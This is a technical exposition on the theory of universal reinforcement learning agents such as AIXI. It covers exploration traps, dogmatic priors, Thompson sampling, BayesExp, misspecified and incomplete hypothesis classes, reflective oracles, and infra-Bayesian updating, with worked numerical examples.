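### Stay or leave

Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave permanently. After it leaves, it receives a reward of 1 per step in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, staying forever has a value of 0.5. For a Bayesian agent, the value of leaving equals the weight it gives to the good environment.

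If that weight is 0.4, the agent stays. Both environments assign probability 1 to the reward of 0.5, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 1 and they remain at 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then faces the same choice with the same beliefs, so it stays again. Discarding hypotheses would not help, since neither environment ever contradicts the history or gives it a lower likelihood than the other does. If the good environment is the true one, the agent gets half the reward it could have had, although all its predictions about its own future are correct.

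Planning further ahead makes no difference, because once the agent has left, it can no longer use what it learns. An optimistic agent leaves immediately because one of its hypotheses predicts a reward of 1 per step. It then earns either twice as much as the Bayesian agent or nothing.

The Bayesian agent would explore much more readily if it could come back. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose only 0.005 by spending a single step outside without a reward. It would then step outside even if it gave the good environment a weight of just 1%.

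### Why AIXI stops exploring

An agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value attainable from its current history and the value of its own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to go to zero with probability one in every environment in the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the average shortfall over all steps so far, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes if the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero.

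Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior. A prior is static if the agent fixes its weights at the start and then changes them only by Bayes' rule. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

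This can happen in a variation on the example where the agent can return after leaving, and gets no reward outside unless a treasure has appeared there. In environment $\nu_k$ the treasure appears at step $k$, and from then on every step outside gives a reward of 1. In environment $\nu_\infty$ it never appears. Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment and has prior weight 1/2, and the discount factor is 0.99.

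A trip outside that finds nothing loses the agent 0.005, and finding the treasure gains it at most 1, so a trip is worthwhile only if the environments in which the treasure has already appeared hold at least about 0.5% of the current weight. If the agent finds nothing, it discards all of these environments, which removes at least 0.5% of the remaining weight. The half of the original weight that belongs to $\nu_\infty$ is never removed, so the agent makes fewer than 140 trips in its whole life.

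Let $T$ be the step of the agent's last trip. In an environment where the treasure appears after $T$, the agent receives the same percepts and so acts the same way. It earns 0.5 per step forever when it could earn 1, so its average shortfall never goes to zero. Other positive weights would change the number of trips but not the outcome, because the weights have a finite sum and the treasures that might have appeared since the last trip eventually become too improbable to look for.

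### Priors that lock in a policy

A badly chosen prior can prevent exploration from the very first step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how to construct one for almost any behaviour. Take a computable policy $\pi$, such as "always stay", and a universal mixture $\xi$. Then define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Because $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class. The new mixture is

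$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in the class keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to its percepts, so their normalized weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. A deviation is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth less than $\varepsilon$ overall. As long as the value of $\pi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, following it is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, and because it never deviates, it never finds out otherwise.

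Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Their theorem requires a computable policy whose expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$, the freedom to choose any universal prior, and an agent that values future reward. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the threat of low reward later doesn't affect its choices, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

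Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two possible actions, the universal machine first reads $m$ extra bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to swap for the other one before passing them to the rest of the program. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so every sequence of actions looks equally good to AIXI, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

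These constructions also undermine other claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the intelligence measure that averages reward over all computable environments, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same universal machine. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be close to the lowest possible. For some universal machines, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two different policies, some environment leads both to the first history where they choose different actions, then rewards one forever and punishes the other.

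A dogmatic machine can be similar to an ordinary one, so it is hard to rule out as a choice nobody would make. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of $\pi$, which is small for "always stay". Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines that a reference machine can imitate with a short prefix, and vice versa, but this shifts the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their result shows that a prior can include every computable environment and still be a terrible guide to action, but it does not show that AIXI would act badly with a sensible prior.

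In some smaller classes of environments, the prior's influence does fade. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and no mistake can permanently cut the agent off from any state. If the agent also plans further and further ahead over time, the Bayesian policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

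### Limits on every agent

Some of AIXI's limits apply to agents of any kind. The earlier argument with "up" and "down" showed that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Lattimore and Hutter proved two further results, both about weak asymptotic optimality.

No agent with a deterministic, computable policy can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The proof uses an environment that runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different action from the one the program outputs. The agent therefore always gets 0, although 1 is always available. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the real world is probably not so hostile. The argument does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable.

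With some discount weights, even an incomputable deterministic agent cannot be weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof uses $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, which makes the agent look further ahead as time passes. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight lies between steps $t$ and $2t-1$. Suppose a better reward becomes available only after the agent has taken an inferior action at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. To be sure of finding such rewards, the agent would have to keep trying this, and each attempt would take up about half of all steps so far, so its average shortfall would never go to zero.

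Under geometric discounting, an agent can explore enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that acts as if the true environment were the first one on a list that is still consistent with its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. In the first million steps, this produces about 14 bursts and roughly a hundred random actions. If the agent's current hypothesis kept leading it to act badly, some burst would eventually consist of the actions that expose the error. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one in all deterministic computable environments. It updates its beliefs only by discarding programs, so its advantage over AIXI comes from the bursts. Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would get the same guarantee if it explored in this way.

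### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for simple choices between uncertain options. The agent reweights its hypotheses as AIXI does, but then draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights and acts as if it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* extends this method to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent draws again after one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all of the remaining discount weight (459 steps with a discount factor of 0.99).

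In the stay-or-leave example, an agent with weight 0.4 on the good environment leaves after the first draw with probability 0.4. Otherwise it stays for 459 steps and learns nothing, so it draws again with the same weights. After ten draws, the chance that it has not left is 0.6%. By the agent's own beliefs, this policy is worse than always staying, with a value at the start of about 0.46 rather than 0.5.

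In return, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. The proof starts from two earlier results that also hold for AIXI: the weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above zero, and nearly all the weight ends up on environments that agree with $\mu$ about what happens under the agent's own policy. A drawn environment $\rho$ is therefore very likely to agree with $\mu$ about what happens under that policy.

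For AIXI, such agreement covers only one plan. The policy of a Thompson sampler includes many, because it always has some chance of drawing $\mu$ and following $\mu$'s optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$, and some chance of doing the same for $\rho$. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ disagreed much about the results of either plan, they would also disagree about the agent's own future. So each plan must have nearly the same value in both environments. If $V^*$ stands for the best attainable value, it follows that

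$$V^*_\mu \;\approx\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \;\leq\; V^*_\rho \;\approx\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

The plan that is optimal for the drawn environment is thus nearly optimal in the true one.

The theorem concerns the expected shortfall, so a single run can still have lapses forever. Suppose the agent would have to take two steps outside to reach a treasure, but there is no treasure. From time to time, it draws an environment that has one and takes the first step. It would then do best to turn back, but it sticks to its plan and takes the second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this produces a shortfall of about 0.005. Such lapses become rarer, but with probability one they never stop, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

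Exploration can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.995, one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayesian agent that considers each of the 100 equally likely to be the best pulls the safe lever forever. Over 100 steps, it loses 0.5 compared with someone who knows the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

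One way to reduce this drawback is to include the mixture itself among the hypotheses, which is possible in the class of all lower semicomputable environments. If the mixture has a prior weight close to 1, the agent draws it almost every time and then acts as AIXI would. The guarantee still applies, though the agent may take much longer to benefit from it.

### Exploring for information

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in a 2013 thesis, normally acts like AIXI but interrupts this with periods of pure exploration. At the start of each period, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn within one effective horizon if it ignored rewards. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its weights,

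$$-\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\log_2 w(\nu \mid h_{<t}),$$

and what it learns by the fall in entropy. If the expected fall exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a whole horizon gathering information. The threshold goes to zero over time, so in the end even small amounts of information are enough to trigger exploration.

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and leaving removes all of it in one step. BayesExp therefore leaves as soon as the threshold is below 0.97. If the good environment had a weight of only 0.001, the entropy would be 0.011 bits, and the agent would wait longer but still leave.

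If the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Thompson sampling does not require this condition on the horizon.

The two agents also explore different things. Suppose leaving led to a reward of either 0 or 0.2 per step. Staying is best in both cases, so a Thompson sampler would never leave. BayesExp would leave just to find out which reward it gets, and would lose at least 0.3 per step forever. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely dangerous or lose a great deal of reward. But by exploring this way, it also learns to predict the results of actions it would not otherwise take.

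### Hypotheses about returns

AIQI, the 2026 agent that predicts its own discounted return for each action, doesn't need hypotheses about the environment. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect than that of Thompson sampling or BayesExp. Kim and Lee proved that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability one, its shortfall eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$. The shortfall need not go to zero, because AIQI never stops taking random actions.

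The proof also depends on these random actions, which give every short sequence of actions a positive probability at all times. So if the agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate, they must also become accurate for short deviations from it. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, so eventually no single change of action would improve its policy by much. Kim and Lee show that if this holds throughout a long enough stretch of the future, the whole policy is close to optimal.

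The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its returns. These returns depend on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the hypotheses must in effect cover the agent itself. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem also requires that at most one action in 10,000 be random, and that the agent distinguish 10,000 levels of return and run about 1,300 predictors in rotation. In Kim and Lee's experiments, at least one action in 100 was random, and the agent used 9 or 13 levels and between 2 and 12 predictors.

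Return predictions are less useful than a model of the environment if the agent learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task takes several actions. Choosing action 1 every time earns 1, starting with action 1 but switching later earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. The agent watches a clumsy player who, after starting with action 1, keeps choosing it to the end only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so it starts with another action and earns 0.3. AIXI would use a model of the task to work out that it could earn 1 by choosing action 1 every time.

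In the original stay-or-leave example, AIQI with these settings would take on average about 20,000 steps to leave by chance alone.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

Any asymptotically optimal agent must eventually leave in that example. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* says that such an agent has to explore all the traps "because they might contain hidden treasure". In the good environment, the agent must leave with probability one, because its shortfall would otherwise stay at 0.5. The bad environment gives the same percepts until the agent leaves, so the agent leaves there with the same probability, even if it considers the good environment extremely unlikely.

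As with the bounds for optimistic agents, a trapped agent counts as optimal under the definition. Discounting also hides the damage. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits 1,000 steps before leaving is still ruined, but it gives up almost none of the value it expects at the start.

The guarantee is much more attractive if mistakes can be undone. The Thompson sampling paper calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly for a long time can switch to the optimal policy and from then on expect almost as much reward as if it had always followed that policy. In such environments, if an agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, the average reward it loses per step over its life, compared with the best policy, also shrinks. This requires the discount weights to fall steadily and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

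With geometric discounting, however, few environments count as recoverable, because the horizon stays the same length and recovery would have to become ever faster. If the horizon instead grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age, the definition covers every finite-state environment in which the agent can always get back to the rewards.

The online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* includes a different proposal for environments with real traps, which is that the agent should leave all exploration to a person or another trusted party. One participant asks why Bayes-optimality would not be enough. The reply is that hardly anything general can be said about how much a Bayesian agent explores, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

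Whether the agent in the example should leave depends on where its weight of 0.4 came from. If the weight reflects real knowledge about what lies outside, staying is sensible, and a guarantee about the distant future does not justify risking ruin. If the weight comes from an arbitrary choice of universal machine, it is not evidence of danger, and the agent may be giving up half its reward for nothing. The agent cannot settle this by staying, because nothing it sees there will change the weights. Someone who already knows what lies outside could tell it, which is a good argument for the proposal to rely on a trusted party.

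### Experiments in small mazes

These guarantees concern the long run, so we can infer little from them about an agent's first few hundred steps. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared several of the agents over shorter periods. Hardly any of these agents except MC-AIXI-CTW had been run before. The experiments are tiny by today's standards, and several of the results have little to do with how the agents update their beliefs.

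As in the earlier browser demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. The grid is 10 by 10, and the agent senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Stepping on an empty tile costs 1 point and bumping into a wall costs 10. In most of the experiments, the dispenser pays 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. In the simplest version, the agent knows the layout and gives equal weight to every possible position of the dispenser. To choose an action, it simulates 600 possible futures, each six steps long. Five actions allow 15,625 sequences of that length, so the agent can try only a small fraction of them. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

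The Bayesian agent did much better with a richer class of hypotheses, in which it was also unsure about the maze's layout and the number of dispensers. With the simpler class, it had no uncertainty left once it found the dispenser, so it stayed there. With the richer class, it still considered a better dispenser possible and explored more of the maze, but it had largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20 by 20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and missed a better one.

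In a deterministic maze, where the dispenser always gives a reward, the MDL agent scored significantly higher than the Bayesian agent. Both agents rule out a position after one visit without a reward, so the update rule cannot explain the difference. The hypotheses differ only in the dispenser's position, so they have no natural ranking by program length. Aslanides and colleagues therefore ranked them row by row from the corner where the agent starts. The MDL agent searched the nearby tiles first, while the Bayesian agent, which weighted all positions equally, went deeper into the maze before it had searched all the nearby tiles. The advantage came from the prior, and a Bayesian agent that gave nearby tiles more weight might have done as well.

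Thompson sampling usually did worse than the Bayesian agent, despite its better guarantee. This is partly because the agent goes to the one tile picked out by each hypothesis it draws and waits there until the next draw, although a dispenser that gives reward with probability 0.75 can usually be detected within a step or two. The rest of the difference comes from the planner. If the tile is more than six steps away, no simulated future reaches it, so the agent can't tell which way to go. In another test, Aslanides and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds of computing time per action. The gap narrowed because Thompson sampling simulates a single environment, which is faster than simulating a mixture.

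The Bayesian agent did worse in the deterministic maze than in the random one, although a dispenser that always gives a reward should be easier to find. Aslanides and colleagues attribute this to how the agent rejects hypotheses. In the deterministic maze, a single visit is enough to rule out a tile, so the agent soon has few hypotheses left, which makes planning with a six-step horizon difficult. If all the remaining tiles are more than six steps away, every simulated future consists of small losses, and the agent wanders aimlessly. In the random maze, a visit without a reward does not rule out a tile, so nearby tiles keep some probability and the planner can still find possible rewards within six steps. The agent's beliefs in the deterministic maze are correct and more precise, but it cannot plan far enough ahead to use them.

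## When no hypothesis is true or hypotheses are incomplete

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. When it isn't, statisticians call the class of hypotheses misspecified, and the update rules fail in different ways.

An agent that discards contradicted programs can run out of them. The four programs in the earlier example print 0000…, 0101…, 0011… and 0110…. If the sequence begins 0111, the first three bits leave only 0110…, and the fourth bit contradicts that one too. The surviving weight is then zero, so the agent cannot divide by it and the rule gives no prediction. This failure is obvious, but it often isn't when an agent reweights noisy hypotheses.

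### Two wrong coins

Suppose an agent considers only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/4 and one with probability 3/4. It gives them equal prior weight, but the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $3^{h-t}$, so they depend only on the lead of heads over tails.

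| Lead of heads | Odds for the 3/4 coin | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.750 |

With a fair coin, the lead is equally likely to go up or down at each toss. Its typical size grows like the square root of the number of tosses, but with probability one it keeps returning to zero and changing sign. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is typical, and it corresponds to odds of about $10^{47}$ to 1. The agent is therefore practically certain of one coin for a long time, then practically certain of the other, and never settles on either. Its prediction is right only when the lead is zero, which happens in a shrinking fraction of steps. Most of the time, the prediction is off by nearly 1/4.

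Such odds only compare the hypotheses with each other. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the agent favours the 3/4 coin by 59,049 to 1, but that coin should have produced about 75 heads, and 55 is 4.6 standard deviations too few. An agent that checked its favoured hypothesis against the data would see that something was wrong, but Bayes' rule doesn't include such a check.

The two coins are equally far from a fair one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the real coin instead lands heads with probability 0.6, the 3/4 coin is closer and gains about 0.32 bits per toss on the 1/4 coin on average. Its weight tends to one, and the agent's predicted probability of heads approaches 0.75. If someone then sells a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 when the next toss is heads, the agent buys it every time and loses 0.10 per toss on average. An agent that believed in the 1/4 coin would refuse the ticket and lose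 nothing, so the hypothesis closest in divergence need not lead to the best decisions.

The threshold rule ends the wavering, but the agent's predictions remain about as bad as those of the reweighting agent. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent discards a coin when the lead reaches five in either direction, because $3^5$ is more than 100. This takes 25 tosses on average, and chance determines which coin it discards. It then keeps the other coin forever. If someone later swapped the fair coin for one of the two coins in the class, the reweighting agent would eventually recognise it, but the threshold agent might already have discarded that coin. An MDL agent keeps both coins available and switches between them forever.

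Misspecification does less harm in some cases than in others. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. A Bayesian who starts out considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely makes the same prediction. In the first example, heads and tails simply alternate. No hypothesis is true, but the prediction approaches 1/2, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. In the second, the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on). At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. The prediction keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

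Both sequences have short programs, so an agent with the universal prior would soon predict them almost perfectly.

### When the truth is not computable

Observations never rule out every program in the universal class, because for any finite history there is a program that contains a copy of it and prints it. Leike and Hutter regard the assumption that the class contains the true environment as rather weak, since the class is so large. But an incomputable environment is outside the class, and in that case there may be no program that stays consistent with the history for long.

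In the worst case, each bit of the sequence is the one to which the universal prior $M$ assigns lower probability, so the agent's most likely prediction is wrong every time. Each bit at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so $M(x_{1:n}) \leq 2^{-n}$. A program of $\ell$ bits that prints $x_{1:n}$ would by itself contribute $2^{-\ell}$ to this probability, so it must have at least $n$ bits. After 1,000 steps, the data have ruled out every program shorter than 1,000 bits. Some programs always remain consistent with the data, but they are at least as long as the data.

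One guarantee holds even when no hypothesis is true. On any sequence, no $\nu$ in the class can assign the data more than $1/w_\nu$ times the probability that the mixture assigns. With weights $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, the total log loss of a predictor with a complexity of 100 bits is therefore never more than 100 bits below the mixture's, however long the sequence. On the hostile sequence, the mixture does no better than coin flips, but no computable predictor does much better.

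Many incomputable environments cause the mixture far less trouble. One example is a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. To predict a million tosses well, it is enough to know the bias to within about a thousandth, which takes roughly 10 bits, and some computable coin has a bias that close. Over the million tosses, the mixture's extra loss from not knowing the bias is little more than those 10 bits, so in practice it learns to predict the coin.

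This remaining guarantee is about coding the observed percepts and does not ensure good decisions. In the bets on the 0.6 coin, the mixture never needed more than one bit beyond the better of its two hypotheses to code the percepts, yet the agent still lost money on average.

### Worlds that contain the agent

Incomputable environments that contain an AIXI agent are hard to dismiss. AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable opponent, but no algorithm computes AIXI's own actions. A world whose percepts depend on a second AIXI's actions is therefore generally outside AIXI's hypothesis class, as is a world that contains the agent itself.

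Agents with limited computing power have a similar problem. If each hypothesis must take less computation to run than the agent does, no hypothesis can exactly model a world containing other agents as powerful as that agent. How much this matters is less clear. In the discussion of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, one reader points out that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a single query with a fully connected network of $n$ points settles which one the box returns, since the answer is $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply is that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class that is feasible to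 learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. The reply seems right about the universe, but the example does show that a hypothesis can be hard to run and still easy to learn.

Game theorists faced this problem earlier. Suppose each player in a game repeated forever gives positive prior weight to the policies the others actually follow (a "grain of truth") and responds optimally to its beliefs. The players then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. It is hard to find a class of policies that contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

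*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each time step $t$, the class has a policy $\pi_t$ that cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also has a policy that never defects first. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside it.

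Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that flip coins and may consult the same device. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, prints a 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

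The oracle's random answers avoid a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where any answer is allowed. Programs that may never print anything don't create a paradox either, because the oracle can assign the probability that they print nothing to 0 or 1.

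A program with access to a reflective oracle can compute the optimal policy for a mixture of all environments that use the same oracle. This class of environments therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Leike and colleagues also constructed a reflective oracle that is limit computable, so a program can approximate it but can't determine when an answer is final.

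The solution assumes that all the agents use the same oracle and that everything in the world can be computed with its help. It also does not solve the exploration problem. Bayesian agents converge to approximate equilibrium if they know the rules of their environment and are uncertain only about each other. If they must learn the environment as well, they may avoid the actions that would teach them about it. Leike and colleagues prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling instead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers reflective oracles a real advance but holds that agents based on them still have major limitations. For example, they need unlimited computation, as AIXI does.

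In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions too. This makes the grain of truth harder to obtain, because the true universe includes the agent's own learning process. The paper again uses reflective oracles to build a hypothesis class that contains this universe along with all computable ones. The agents can then form consistent predictions of each other, even though each prediction is partly about the others' predictions.

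A universal prior over universes also makes an agent expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the two can share much of the same program. The agents provably converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how strongly the others' choices correlate with its own. The result is limited because these beliefs may overstate or understate the real similarity. For example, two agents may cooperate because each wrongly takes the other for a near copy. The result also relies on agents treating their own actions as evidence, which causal decision theorists reject.

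### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A hypothesis can also be incomplete. Some programs in the universal class stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. To plan, the agent must decide what rewards to assign to the missing probability.

Because a program may stop printing, a semimeasure's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and collects no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on value under ignorance, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. On this reading, something will still happen, but the program has failed to predict it. The semimeasure then represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The agent can value a policy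 by its expected return under the worst distribution in that set.

Their example has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky one gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so these weights add up to 1. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth

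$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\times 2 \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac23$$

if stopping means death, because the environment is still running at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. An agent that reads the shortfall this way plays safe.

If the shortfall means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst outcome after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy therefore earns at least 1 at each step and 2 while the predictions last, so its value is $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$, and the agent chooses it. Normalisation, which ignores programs once they stop, gives the risky policy an even higher value.

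| Treatment of the shortfall | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, rewards 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst case, a reward of 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

In the third row the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which is the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the ordinary value function gives the same result on both readings whenever no reward is negative and 0 is possible. Most of the theory of AIXI therefore doesn't depend on which reading is used.

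The choice matters again when rewards can be negative. If we subtract 3 from every reward in the example, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. On the death reading, the safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, because death ends the losses. The agent switches to the policy likely to kill it, although the difference between the two actions' rewards has not changed. With the worst-case rule, all values drop by 3, to −2 and −5/3, so the ranking does not change.

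Neither reading is obviously correct. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and it would be odd if it did, since a program may stop printing just because it is stuck in an endless search. But they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and one could equally look for a principled way to normalise. A technical advantage of the worst-case rule is that, for a broad range of goals, a program can approximate its values from below, which is not always possible on the death reading.

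### Sets of environments as hypotheses

One can apply the same idea deliberately by using hypotheses that leave part of the world open. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when someone has no basis for assigning probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) represents this uncertainty by a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose an urn has 100 red and black balls, and all one knows is that at least 25 are red. The credal set then contains every distribution in which the probability of red is between 0.25 and 1. A cautious agent would pay at most 25 for a ticket that pays 100 if the next ball is red, because 25 is the ticket's worst-case expected value.

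One could replace the two wrong coins with a single hypothesis that each toss lands heads with some probability between 1/4 and 3/4. This hypothesis is true of both the fair coin and the 0.6 coin. An agent with this hypothesis would refuse the losing ticket at 0.70, but it would also refuse a ticket at 0.40, which is a bargain for either coin.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with a stronger opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. A powerful predictor chooses which one to ask. A player who bets wins 1.10 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to his answers, so he expects to gain 0.05 per bet. But the predictor knows how he would answer each question, and if he would get either wrong, it asks one he would get wrong. This happens three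 times in four, so Bob loses 0.475 per round on average. Ingrid's hypothesis is the set of all ways the predictor might choose. Every bet loses under some member of the set, so she declines to bet.

AIXI would also stop losing, though only after some losses. A world in which its bets win a quarter of the time is an ordinary stochastic environment, and AIXI would soon give it most of the weight. The example therefore counts more against Bob's fixed assumption than against reweighting. Ingrid's method is more useful against opponents whose pattern no hypothesis captures.

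Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and plan with such sets. Its hardest part turned out to be the update. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use two environments to explain why. In each, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails".

- In the first environment, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
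- In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has no probabilities for the two environments, so it wants the plan with the highest value in its worst case. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in the first environment but only 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. The best plan is therefore to always say "tails", because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

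Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this probability 1/2, so an obvious update leaves both in the set. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It might even abandon the plan if saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 instead of 0 in the second environment. "Heads" would then have the better worst case, though always saying "tails" would still be the better plan from the start.

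The remedy is to remember the reward each environment would have given if the coin had landed tails. Tails contributes $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the expected reward in the first environment and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in the second.

| Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

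With these amounts included, the agent again prefers "tails".

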